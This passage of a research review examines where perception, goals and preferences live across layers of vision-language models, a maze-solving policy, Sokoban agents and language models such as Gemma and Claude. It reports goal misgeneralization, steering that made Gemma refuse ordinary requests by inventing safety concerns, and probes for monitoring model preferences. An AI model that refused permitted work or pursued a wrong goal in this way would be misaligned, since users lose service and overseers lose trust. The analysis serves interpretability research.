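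The two kinds of question also differ in difficulty, as LLaVA's starting scores show. A fairer comparison would use one set of pictures and ask two questions about each, such as how many tablets there are and how many milligrams they contain. The experimenter could choose pictures so that the model is equally accurate on both questions before any intervention, and require answers of the same length.

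Even a perfect profile of the layers could miss a mixture of functions within a single layer. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FRISM*, argue that "a layer is not the atomic unit of model capability". They took the changes that reasoning training had made to each layer of a text model and split them into components, ordered by size. When they added these components to a vision-language model, different ones worked best at different strengths, so a single setting for the whole layer was a compromise. This result favours intervening on parts of layers, but the components come from a mathematical decomposition of the weights, and one that helps reasoning may also carry visual content.

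### Early, middle and late layers

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for both seeing and reasoning abilities in Qwen2.5-VL-7B before it had any of the reasoning training they were studying. They divided the 28 layers of its language model into thirds.

To locate vision, Li and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as the printed word or the number of objects. They replaced the activations of one picture's image tokens with the other's at a single layer, and counted how often the answer changed. To locate reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved mathematics problems without pictures. Simple recognition depended mostly on the early third of the layers. Reading text, counting and locating objects depended on the early and middle thirds, and reasoning depended mostly on the late third. They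 warn that these regions are "a functional reference frame rather than precise architectural boundaries".

The warning is justified, and the comparison has a deeper problem. Swapping the image tokens before the first layer gives the model the other picture, so the answer should nearly always change. Swapping them after the last layer cannot change the answer, because the model produces its answer from a different position and no layer remains to carry information there. If the new activations pass through the remaining layers, as the paper's appendix describes, the effect has to fall with depth in any model of this kind. Skipping layers has no such built-in decline, so vision would tend to appear earlier than reasoning even if both used the same layers.

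The reasoning test also limited each answer to 128 tokens. Many written solutions to mathematics problems are longer, so skipping a layer could raise the error rate just by making the model wordier.

Shi and colleagues, who introduced the swapping method, replaced the stored information about a picture at only one layer. This shows at which layer the model uses the picture while it writes its answer. Their main test model was also Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Swapping affected recognition most in layers 0 to 10 but had some effect at almost every depth. The effect on counting peaked around layer 12, on locating objects at layer 18, and on reading text at layer 22.

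Layer 22 is in the last third, where Li and colleagues place reasoning. A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the late position. When they removed the image tokens from the last 8 layers, accuracy on a test of reading text fell from 82.2% to 5.5%. Accuracy hardly changed on illustrated science questions (87.2% before and 87.4% after) or on a test of whether an object was present (86.1% before and 86.2% after).

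This is strong evidence against a simple order from perception to reasoning. Reading a label is about as perceptual as any task these models perform, yet it depends on the picture at later layers than answering a science question does. In the Tylenol photograph, the model would probably use the number of tablets about ten layers before the number printed on the bottle. The depth also seems to vary within a single kind of task. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) rejects using one fixed layer to find the relevant part of a picture, because the best layer depends on the question.

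### What reinforcement learning changed

Li and colleagues mainly asked what reinforcement learning adds to a vision-language model after initial training on examples. They compared three publicly available series of models, scoring three abilities separately. A model scored on vision if it answered a question correctly with the picture but incorrectly with a black image in its place. It scored on "vision-to-reasoning" if it answered a mathematical question correctly both from the picture and from a written description of it. The reasoning score was its accuracy on text-only mathematics problems.

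In all three series, reinforcement learning increased attention from the model's written reasoning to the image tokens, mainly in the middle and late layers. The vision score did not improve consistently. The researchers then built hybrids by combining layers from the models before and after reinforcement learning. A hybrid that took its middle and late thirds from the model after reinforcement learning scored 3 to 5 points higher on vision-to-reasoning and 1 to 4 points higher on reasoning than the model before it.

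Other hybrids fit this account badly. In the MMR1 series, taking only the early third of the layers from the later model raised the reasoning score from 60% to 79%, while the complete later model scored just 62%. Either the early layers could also transfer a large gain, or combining layers from two models has effects that reveal little about either one.

Li and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning while keeping one third of the layers fixed.

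| Training | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34% | 21% | 26% |
| All layers trained | 33% | 29% | 34% |
| Early third fixed | 35% | 31% | 36% |
| Middle third fixed | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Late third fixed | 30% | 27% | 34% |

The results don't support their conclusion that the gains depend on changes to the late layers. With the late third of the layers fixed, the reasoning score still rose from 26% to 34%, as it did when every layer could change, and the vision-to-reasoning score rose by 6 points instead of 8. Fixing the middle third gave the best reasoning score and the worst vision score. The experiment does suggest that training the early layers was unnecessary, since fixing them harmed none of the three abilities.

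The finding about attention has better support. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained a smaller Qwen model by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. In one, the player crosses a frozen lake while avoiding holes. A probe on the image encoder's output identified the number of holes with 66% to 69% accuracy throughout training. At layer 17 of the 36-layer language model, a probe's accuracy rose from 81% to 92%. The language model had already made the number easier to decode before this training, and reinforcement learning made it easier still.

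Zhang and colleagues then increased the untrained model's attention to image tokens. Doing this in the second half of the layers raised its accuracy at counting holes from 28.9% to 33.9%, while doing it in the first half raised it to 31.7%. The second half also gave the larger gain in the other three environments, though the differences were small. Late layers therefore seem to use visual information better when they attend more to the image, which makes it hard to describe them as purely cognitive.

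### Reasoning over many forward passes

A model that writes out its reasoning uses all of its layers again for every token, so the reasoning does not have to fit into the late layers of a single forward pass. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) tested this in *From Perception to Integration* with four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Without written reasoning, the models averaged 87% to 91% on four simple tasks, such as naming the colour of a marked shape or judging which side had more dots. When a question combined these demands by asking which side of a scene had more red circles, with some shapes partly hidden, average accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

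Written reasoning raised the average to 75.5%. A stricter measure, which required correct answers for both pictures in a nearly identical pair, rose from 21.0% to 61.8%. Xu and colleagues also applied a probe to one layer in each model during reasoning, and it identified the correct answer more accurately as the model wrote more. Because the layer stayed the same, depth cannot explain the probe's improvement.

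Xu and colleagues found that, for single judgements, the answer could be read from the image tokens at several depths. Swapping image tokens between matched pictures at early and middle layers influenced the answer, but swapping them at the last layer tested did so less consistently. Some judgements could still be read from the image tokens at that layer, so these tokens can contain a visual fact that the model no longer takes from them.

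The labels "perception" and "reasoning" also fit some tasks poorly. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that people often solve by attending to one thing after another. People recognize up to about four to six objects almost at once but have to count larger groups. The models were less accurate on images that took people longer to count, especially when shapes overlapped. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour helped the models, perhaps because they could then list the shapes in words. Counting three objects may require only perception, while counting 16 may require a procedure much like reasoning. An experiment that treats all counting as perception could therefore locate perception at different depths in the network depending on the number of objects.

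### Larger models and Visual Room 2.0

*Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks models six questions about each of 350 pictures with accompanying text from Reddit. Three questions test perception, from colours and objects to descriptions of whole scenes, and three test cognition, including sarcasm, causes and people's intentions. Ten models averaged 79.1% on perception and 71.1% on cognition. In the Qwen3-VL family, cognition improved more with model size, rising from 65% to 75% between the 2-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models, while perception rose from 80% to 84%.

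This difference is not direct evidence about layers, because the researchers scored only the models' answers. A larger model can have more layers, wider layers or both, and any of these changes could improve its answers about sarcasm. Perception scores also had less room to improve. The largest model made about a fifth fewer errors than the smallest on perception and somewhat more than a quarter fewer on cognition, a much smaller difference than the one between gains of 4 and 10 points.

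The researchers also separately examined the pictures for which a model had answered the perceptual questions correctly. Its accuracy on cognition barely changed. They took this as evidence that the two abilities are functionally independent. But the perceptual questions may have tested the wrong details. A model can correctly name the colour of someone's shirt and still miss the facial expression that shows a remark is sarcastic.

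*See, Think, Use* (2026) offers a more careful behavioural test. It measures seeing by asking the model to mark every relevant object, and thinking by replacing the picture with a description. It then uses pairs of pictures to check whether the model's answers follow what it saw. The answers usually did, except when a picture contradicted a common expectation. Like Visual Room 2.0, the test needs no access to a model's weights. It can distinguish a failure to see from a failure to use what was seen, but it doesn't locate either in the network. An experimenter could combine it with interventions on single layers to find out whether the two failures have different profiles across the network.

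## Where a goal acts in a maze-solving network

In a maze game, the goal is an object in a picture, and an experimenter can move it without changing anything else. This makes a small game-playing network a good test of whether goals occupy layers of their own. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that moves a mouse towards a piece of cheese in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

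The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, followed by a few ordinary layers that give a probability for each move the mouse can make. At every step it receives a picture of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. Di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes walked past the turning to the cheese and on towards the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

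### The cheese and the corner

In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which one it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore used about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is the accuracy of always predicting that it will. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, and when it was close to the decision square, both in steps along the path and in a straight line ignoring the walls.

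The role of straight-line distance is surprising because the reward is delayed only by the number of steps the agent must take. Cheese two squares away may be twenty steps away by the only open path. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent to it, so its pursuit of the goal depends partly on how the maze looks.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving the straight-line distance out of the regression lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, while leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered it to 75.9%. The straight-line distance also correlates with the number of steps at 0.89, which makes their effects hard to separate. Among 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, the straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

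Stronger evidence that perception can shape a goal comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents had to choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape. The paper found that they seemed to prefer colour because they had learned to detect the goal through one arbitrary colour channel. An apparent preference between two goals can therefore come from how a network detects an object.

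### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The grids of activations in a convolutional layer are called channels. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere.

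The researchers tested whether the network uses these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. In a control where the other maze had different walls but the cheese in the same place, the most likely move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the move mainly through the location of the cheese, although the 11% suggests they also carry some other information.

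The effect was much smaller when the researchers averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% for 11 other channels. The average probably understates the effect at squares where the cheese and the corner require different steps, because at most squares the same step leads towards both.

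In the most striking experiment, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this kind of control, they calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step from square $s_i$. $P$ is thus a typical probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, it averaged 0.647 over all the squares they targeted through channel 55, and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. Even at 0.647 per step, the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still get there after a detour.

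Control was partial, and it weakened as the target moved away from the usual route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any change to the channels. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find.

The researchers could also make the mouse ignore the cheese. With the mouse at its starting square, they recorded the activations at the same layer with and without cheese, and took the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector at every mouse position greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese. This result is trivial at the starting square, where the subtraction gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. But the mouse often moved as if the cheese were absent even at other squares, for which the vector had not been computed, though in a few mazes it did not.

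The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The vector therefore seems to erase the cheese from one place on the map. If it lowered a general attraction to cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

### Two readings of the map

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. On this reading, the same map registers an object and moves the agent. A high activation marks the location of the cheese, and it attracts the mouse even if the experimenter added the activation. Perception and goal would then share activations as well as a layer. On the format account, the map-like layout would make these activations perceptual, even though they steer behaviour.

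On the other reading, the channels only encode where the cheese is, and the goal lies in how later weights use that location. A mouse that avoided cheese would need the same information. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) come close to this reading in the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, where they describe the channels as "inputs to goal-oriented circuits". A reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation and not just as its belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied by defining the motivation as whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a target that tracks the cheese, which includes channel 55 by definition.

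The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but there is also a factual question of whether the map itself changes when the cheese becomes more or less worth pursuing. Redirecting the mouse does not answer this, because an experimenter can redirect it equally well by moving the cheese in the picture, and that does not show that the goal is in the pixels. Changing the cheese's location at any stage that carries it towards the output would also redirect the mouse.

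The existing results suggest that the map only encodes a location. In the control experiment, the replacement activations came from mazes with different walls, where the cheese could be many more steps away and less attractive to the mouse. If the channels encoded how attractive the cheese was, replacing their activations should often have changed the mouse's move, but it did so in only 11% of mazes. This argument has a weakness, because the distance between the cheese and the corner predicts the mouse's choice better than the walls do, and the control kept the cheese in the same place.

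*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a follow-up post on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to directions for the mouse. Channel 73, for example, corresponds to "right". When it was highly active at a decision square, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, whether or not the cheese was in its usual region. The path to the right led to the cheese in 98% of mazes when the cheese was in that region, but in only 33% when it was elsewhere. In the rest, that path led to the corner.

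Channel 121 corresponds to "up" in the same way. When it was set to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. The channel therefore influences the move, and in these mazes its influence was usually harmful.

The direction channels already favour the corner over the cheese in many mazes, so at least part of the choice between them must happen before the final layers. Together, the two studies suggest that the network represents an object's location about halfway through and a direction of movement near the end. This resembles a progression from stimulus-driven to output-directed content. The findings do not establish a border between the two, because the researchers looked for different things at two depths and did not follow either through the layers in between. The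 cheese map might continue to the last convolutional layer alongside the directions.

### An experiment to decide between them

To find out whether the map contains the goal, an experimenter has to change the value of the cheese without changing its location. They could train a network on mazes where the colour of the frame determines whether reaching the cheese earns a reward or a penalty, and where a separate exit always earns a small reward. The network would have to register the cheese in both cases but approach it only when it earns a reward.

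The experimenter would then take two mazes that differ only in the frame and copy the activations around the cheese from the rewarded maze into the penalized one. The activations near the frame would have to be left alone, because copying the cue could also change the mouse's move. If the halfway map contained the goal, the mouse should begin to approach the cheese. If the map encoded only the location, the copying should change nothing, and adding a false cheese to the map should attract the mouse with one frame and repel it with the other. Repeating the test at every layer would show the depth at which value is first attached to the location.

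Some researchers doubt that a search inside a network can find its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports that classifiers given the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks could not learn to tell which of two tasks each network had been trained for. The paper concludes that goals are "not directly encoded", because many different sets of weights can realize the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every network. But recognizing a goal from the weights of unfamiliar networks is much harder than changing one network's activations and observing what it does, so the result doesn't rule out the experiment with the coloured frames.

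### Plans in Sokoban

Later research on game-playing agents has studied plans as well as goal locations. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and the player must think several moves ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction the next push would go. The probes worked about equally well at all three layers, and much better than probes on the picture alone.

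The researchers then used the probes' directions to steer the agent, trying to make it choose the longer of two routes in specially designed levels. Steering at layer 1, 2 or 3 made the agent push a box along the longer route in 56%, 73% and 81% of levels respectively, and made it walk the longer route itself in 95%, 90% and 99%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34% of levels. Steering affected both kinds of plan from the first layer on, but only the box plans became easier to change with depth.

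The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the plan in the last layer became a better prediction of the agent's later actions. The network appeared to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Much of this planning takes place over repeated runs through the same layers.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined every channel in a network of the same design. The next table shows the number of channels of each type in each layer, using the paper's labels.

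| What the channel represents | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations, mostly of targets | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Future path of a box | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Future path of the agent | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Paths in several directions | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| The next move | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 11 | 8 | 2 |

The 59 channels for future paths are spread almost evenly across the layers, with 19 in layer 1 and 20 in each of the others. Channels for locations also appear in every layer. Only the channels for the next move are confined to one layer, the last, which feeds the output. The network therefore has a specialized place for its next move, but none for its targets or longer plans.

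Interventions support these labels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of solved levels fell by 58%. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered it by 11%. Changing one group of next-move channels made the agent take a different move of the researchers' choice in 99.7% of cases, compared with 86% for the channels that represent box paths.

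This spread across layers may be largely due to the network's design. Every layer receives the encoded picture directly, and the last layer's output returns to the first layer on the next run, so there was little reason to expect perception in layer 1 and planning in layer 3. The main structures also appeared in four more networks that the researchers trained separately, but all of them had the same design and played the same game.

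Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the Sokoban network's weights build a plan, and their findings also bear on the two readings of the cheese map. Targets start paths with positive activations, while walls add negative ones that can cancel a path. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker. An activation in a path channel represents a possible push and also helps determine whether the network chooses it. This supports the idea that one map can both describe a situation and evaluate what to do in it.

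Yet the preference for short routes seems to come from the weights rather than the activations. The agent received a small penalty for each step during training, but the path channels do not become weaker for longer paths. The weights extend every path at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually reaches its target first and is chosen. To test this, the researchers drew two partial paths into the network's activations, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the 13-step path over the 7-step path. Part of the agent's goal is therefore in how the weights process the map, as the location-only reading of the cheese channels would suggest.

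### Goals in transformer agents

Transformers provide some evidence of a change with depth. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer that learned to predict the behaviour of agents moving between subgoals in a grid. The accuracy of a linear probe for the current subgoal rose from 30% to about 50% roughly in the middle of the network. But the training data did not label the subgoals, so the network had to infer them from the agents' behaviour. The later layers may do better only because this inference takes several steps.

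Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on mazes written as text. A nonlinear probe could recover a rough map of the maze from an intermediate layer, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly before the model wrote out its reasoning, but only 60% afterward.

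In contrast, another decoder predicted the next move more accurately after the reasoning (66%) than before it (42%). Both comparisons keep the layer fixed, so the shift in information from the goal's location to the next action came from the text the model wrote in between.

The model also showed something like the mouse's attraction to nearby cheese. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some mazes that had no door to open. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

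Changing the goal inside the model was much harder than in the maze network. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues moved the goal or the agent in the text and patched the resulting activations into the original run. The model's choice of move changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. Neither result shows where the model represents the goal, because patching every layer at the maze tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, and patching every layer at the last token copies in the activations from which the model produces its answer. Patching a single layer at the probed tokens had no effect, perhaps because attention could still retrieve the original location from the maze tokens.

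## Where preferences, values and refusals act in language models

The maze experiments changed where a goal was, but not how much the network valued it. Researchers can study value more closely in language models. They can ask a model to choose between two tasks, estimate how strongly it favours each, and then try to change that preference without changing the tasks.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive representations, which concern what a thing is like, from evaluative ones, which concern how favourable the thing is to the model in its current context. In the paper's example, a model could represent an ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. Representing 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol as dangerous is, by itself, only a description of the dose.

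To count as evaluative in the study, a representation must pass three tests. It must predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, its response to a task must change when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it must change the model's choices. The second test best distinguishes evaluative representations from merely descriptive ones. For example, a representation of harmfulness could predict the choices of a model that avoids harmful tasks, but it would stay the same if the model came to prefer them.

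### From choices to utilities

Gilg and colleagues studied Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. They collected 6,000 tasks, including everyday requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete.

From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers the task to others. They used a Thurstonian model, in which a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model prefers task $i$ to task $j$ is then

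$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If two utilities differ by 1 and each task has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the preferred task 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

Next, the researchers presented each task alone and recorded the activations around the end of the user's message. They trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from these activations and called the probe's weights the preference vector. On tasks outside the training set, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they held out a whole topic and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

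A probe might predict the utilities by recognizing the kinds of task that a model prefers. To test this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a separate text encoder, a network that represents the content of a text but was not used to make the choices. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately, especially on new topics. The result also did not depend on the main set of harmful requests. Leaving that set out barely changed the preference vector (the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.96), while leaving out a set of ordinary instructions changed it more (0.71).

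The probe also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, although it was not trained on that comparison. The model may favour saying true things, or the direction may represent something broader than preference, such as approval.

### The same task under another persona

To change the model's preferences, Gilg and colleagues gave it a persona, a character described in the prompt. Their "evil" persona enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied an answer that fulfilled each request, and scored the activations at the end of the answer. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

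| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the harmful version scored higher on the preference vector. The text encoder received the same conversation, including the persona, but its score did not change sign.

The flip appeared clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer, so it is less general than the table suggests. In Qwen at the end of the answer, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse. The encoder's gap also shrank by about two thirds, and its scores for true and false statements reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie. The encoder is therefore somewhat sensitive to personas, though the preference vector was considerably more sensitive in this comparison.

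Smaller changes in preference provide better evidence. When the prompt contained "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in step with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. A probe that only detected mentions of cheese would have responded the same way to both prompts. In another experiment, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either liked or disliked a subject. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score differed between the two versions. The task on that subject ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

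Personas seem to share some of this representation. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, yet predictions from a probe trained on the default assistant had a weak positive correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. Personas created by training rather than a prompt may not all share the representation. When Qwen was fine-tuned to be sadistic, probes trained on the original and fine-tuned versions transferred poorly to each other, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. Probes transferred better in a similar test on Llama models fine-tuned to have other characters.

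### Steering the choice

In the steering test, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. At the strongest setting, the added vector was 6% as long as an average activation. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they steered against it and about 99% of the time when they steered towards it. A random vector of the same length had no effect. They had selected the layer using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on a separate 150 pairs, but they set the 6% limit after seeing the results.

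The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down reliably turned the model away from it, but steering one up had little effect, perhaps because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly.

A direction could control choices by marking a task as the one to do, without representing it as good. The researchers ruled out one version of this explanation, that the vector makes the model follow its persona more closely, because applying the vector to harmless tasks made the evil persona choose them. They accept that the vector could still affect how prominent a task is in the prompt. Their examples of open-ended steering suggest something more like an attitude. When steered strongly in the negative direction, Gemma refused ordinary requests by inventing safety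 concerns, while in the positive direction it turned down some work as beneath it.

The preference vector is enough to change a choice, but removing it gave no evidence that Gemma needs it. Removing its direction from every token left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more of them, which is surprising because a random direction among 5,376 dimensions should usually carry little information. Other directions also predicted utilities, though only the original one worked well on new topics.

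### Reading at layer 32 and steering at layer 23

Steering with the preference vector had its largest effects between layers 17 and 26 of Gemma, with a peak at layer 23, 37% of the way through the model. The preference probe generalized best later, at layer 32, 52% of the way through.

A probe at layer 2 already had a correlation of about 0.6 with utilities. The correlation rose smoothly to a plateau at layers 26 to 35 and then slowly declined, so preferences did not appear suddenly at any one layer. However, the probe directions from layers 2 to 17 were almost perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59.

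In one measurement, a probe at layer 23 predicted held-out preference utilities with a score of 0.87, about as well as the probe at layer 32. The gap between probing and steering mostly reflects how quickly steering stopped working after layer 26, not a lack of information before layer 32.

Part of the explanation is that the researchers steered the tokens of the tasks but trained the probe on a different part of the text, the marker that closes the user's message. To test how this marker affects a choice, they gave Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the marker's activations into the original run. Copying them at any layer up to 24 almost never changed the choice. At each layer from 28 to 34, it changed the choice more than half the time, and from layer 35 on the effect almost disappeared.

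The marker's activations partly encoded just the position of the preferred task. On a smaller set of prompts, copying these activations at all layers changed 84% of choices. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activations still changed 31% of choices.

These results suggest that in layers 17 to 26, the tokens of each task carry information that affects how the model compares the tasks. Later positions then appear to collect the result, and the closing marker holds it until about layer 34. This would explain why steering the task tokens in later layers has little effect, since the model has already used their information by then. Csordás and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama, where the second half of the layers had almost no influence on later tokens.

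Some decline with depth was inevitable, as with the swapped image tokens in vision-language models, but the architecture does not require the effect to disappear by the middle of the network. It also does not explain why the effect is weak before layer 17, where a change has the most layers left to act through. Perhaps the early probes rely on features that correlate with preferred tasks but that the model doesn't use to compare tasks.

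A developer could reasonably monitor a model's preferences at layer 32 or even layer 50, but would have to intervene earlier to change how the model values a task. Editing the task's tokens at layer 50 could change the probe's score without changing the model's choice.

An accurate probe did not guarantee effective steering in Qwen-3.5-122B either. The probe's correlation was 0.95 at the best layer, higher than in Gemma, yet steering at the usual strength changed the probability of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design may be responsible, because it sends each token through different parts of the network. The experiment was also small, with only ten pairs of tasks, and may have missed the layers where steering works. It tested six of Qwen's 48 layers, including layers 12 and 24 but none in between. In Gemma,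 steering was most effective 27% to 42% of the way through the network, which would correspond to Qwen's layers 13 to 20.

### Emotion vectors and preferences in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar difference between reading and steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the emotion vectors they had built from stories. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

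They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words naming the activity. An activity's Elo score correlated positively with its "blissful" score ($r = 0.71$) and negatively with its "hostile" score ($r = -0.74$).

To test whether the emotions affected the choices, the researchers steered half of the activities at middle layers and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its contests against another would win about 77% of them after the rise and about 15% after the fall. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion had predicted preferences.

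This is good evidence that the vectors can influence preferences, but the steering was strong. Each added vector was half as long as an average activation, and the researchers applied it at several layers. At this strength, Claude sometimes lost track of what the activity was. When steered with the "blissful" vector and asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day. At a lower strength, it still mentioned the fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming". Steering at full strength may therefore have changed how the model described activities as well as how it evaluated them.

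The researchers repeated both measurements across layers for "blissful" and "hostile". The correlation between these emotions and preferences was similar at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The correlation alone therefore gave almost no indication of where to intervene. The researchers suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may use the pleasantness of the emotion on each option's tokens to pick out the preferred one.

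The study measured which option the model said it would prefer, whereas in the other study Gemma had to carry out the task it chose. But both found that changing an option's representation worked best before the later layers.

### Expected success and liking

A model can expect to do well at a task without favouring it. For example, it might be likely to format a spreadsheet correctly but prefer to write a poem. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a representation of expected success in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of expected reward from the current situation onward. In their study, this is the likelihood that the model's present approach will achieve its goal.

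Jiang and colleagues had another model write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The user responds only with +1 or −1. After the player discovers the rule, each new paragraph satisfies it at some point in the text. For the first such paragraph, they subtracted the mean activation before that point from the mean activation after it.

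At layers 21 and 22, this direction, the value axis, separated the two parts of a paragraph very well, even for rules outside the original set. But in both the original and new examples, the part with the higher value always comes later, so the axis could partly represent position in the paragraph.

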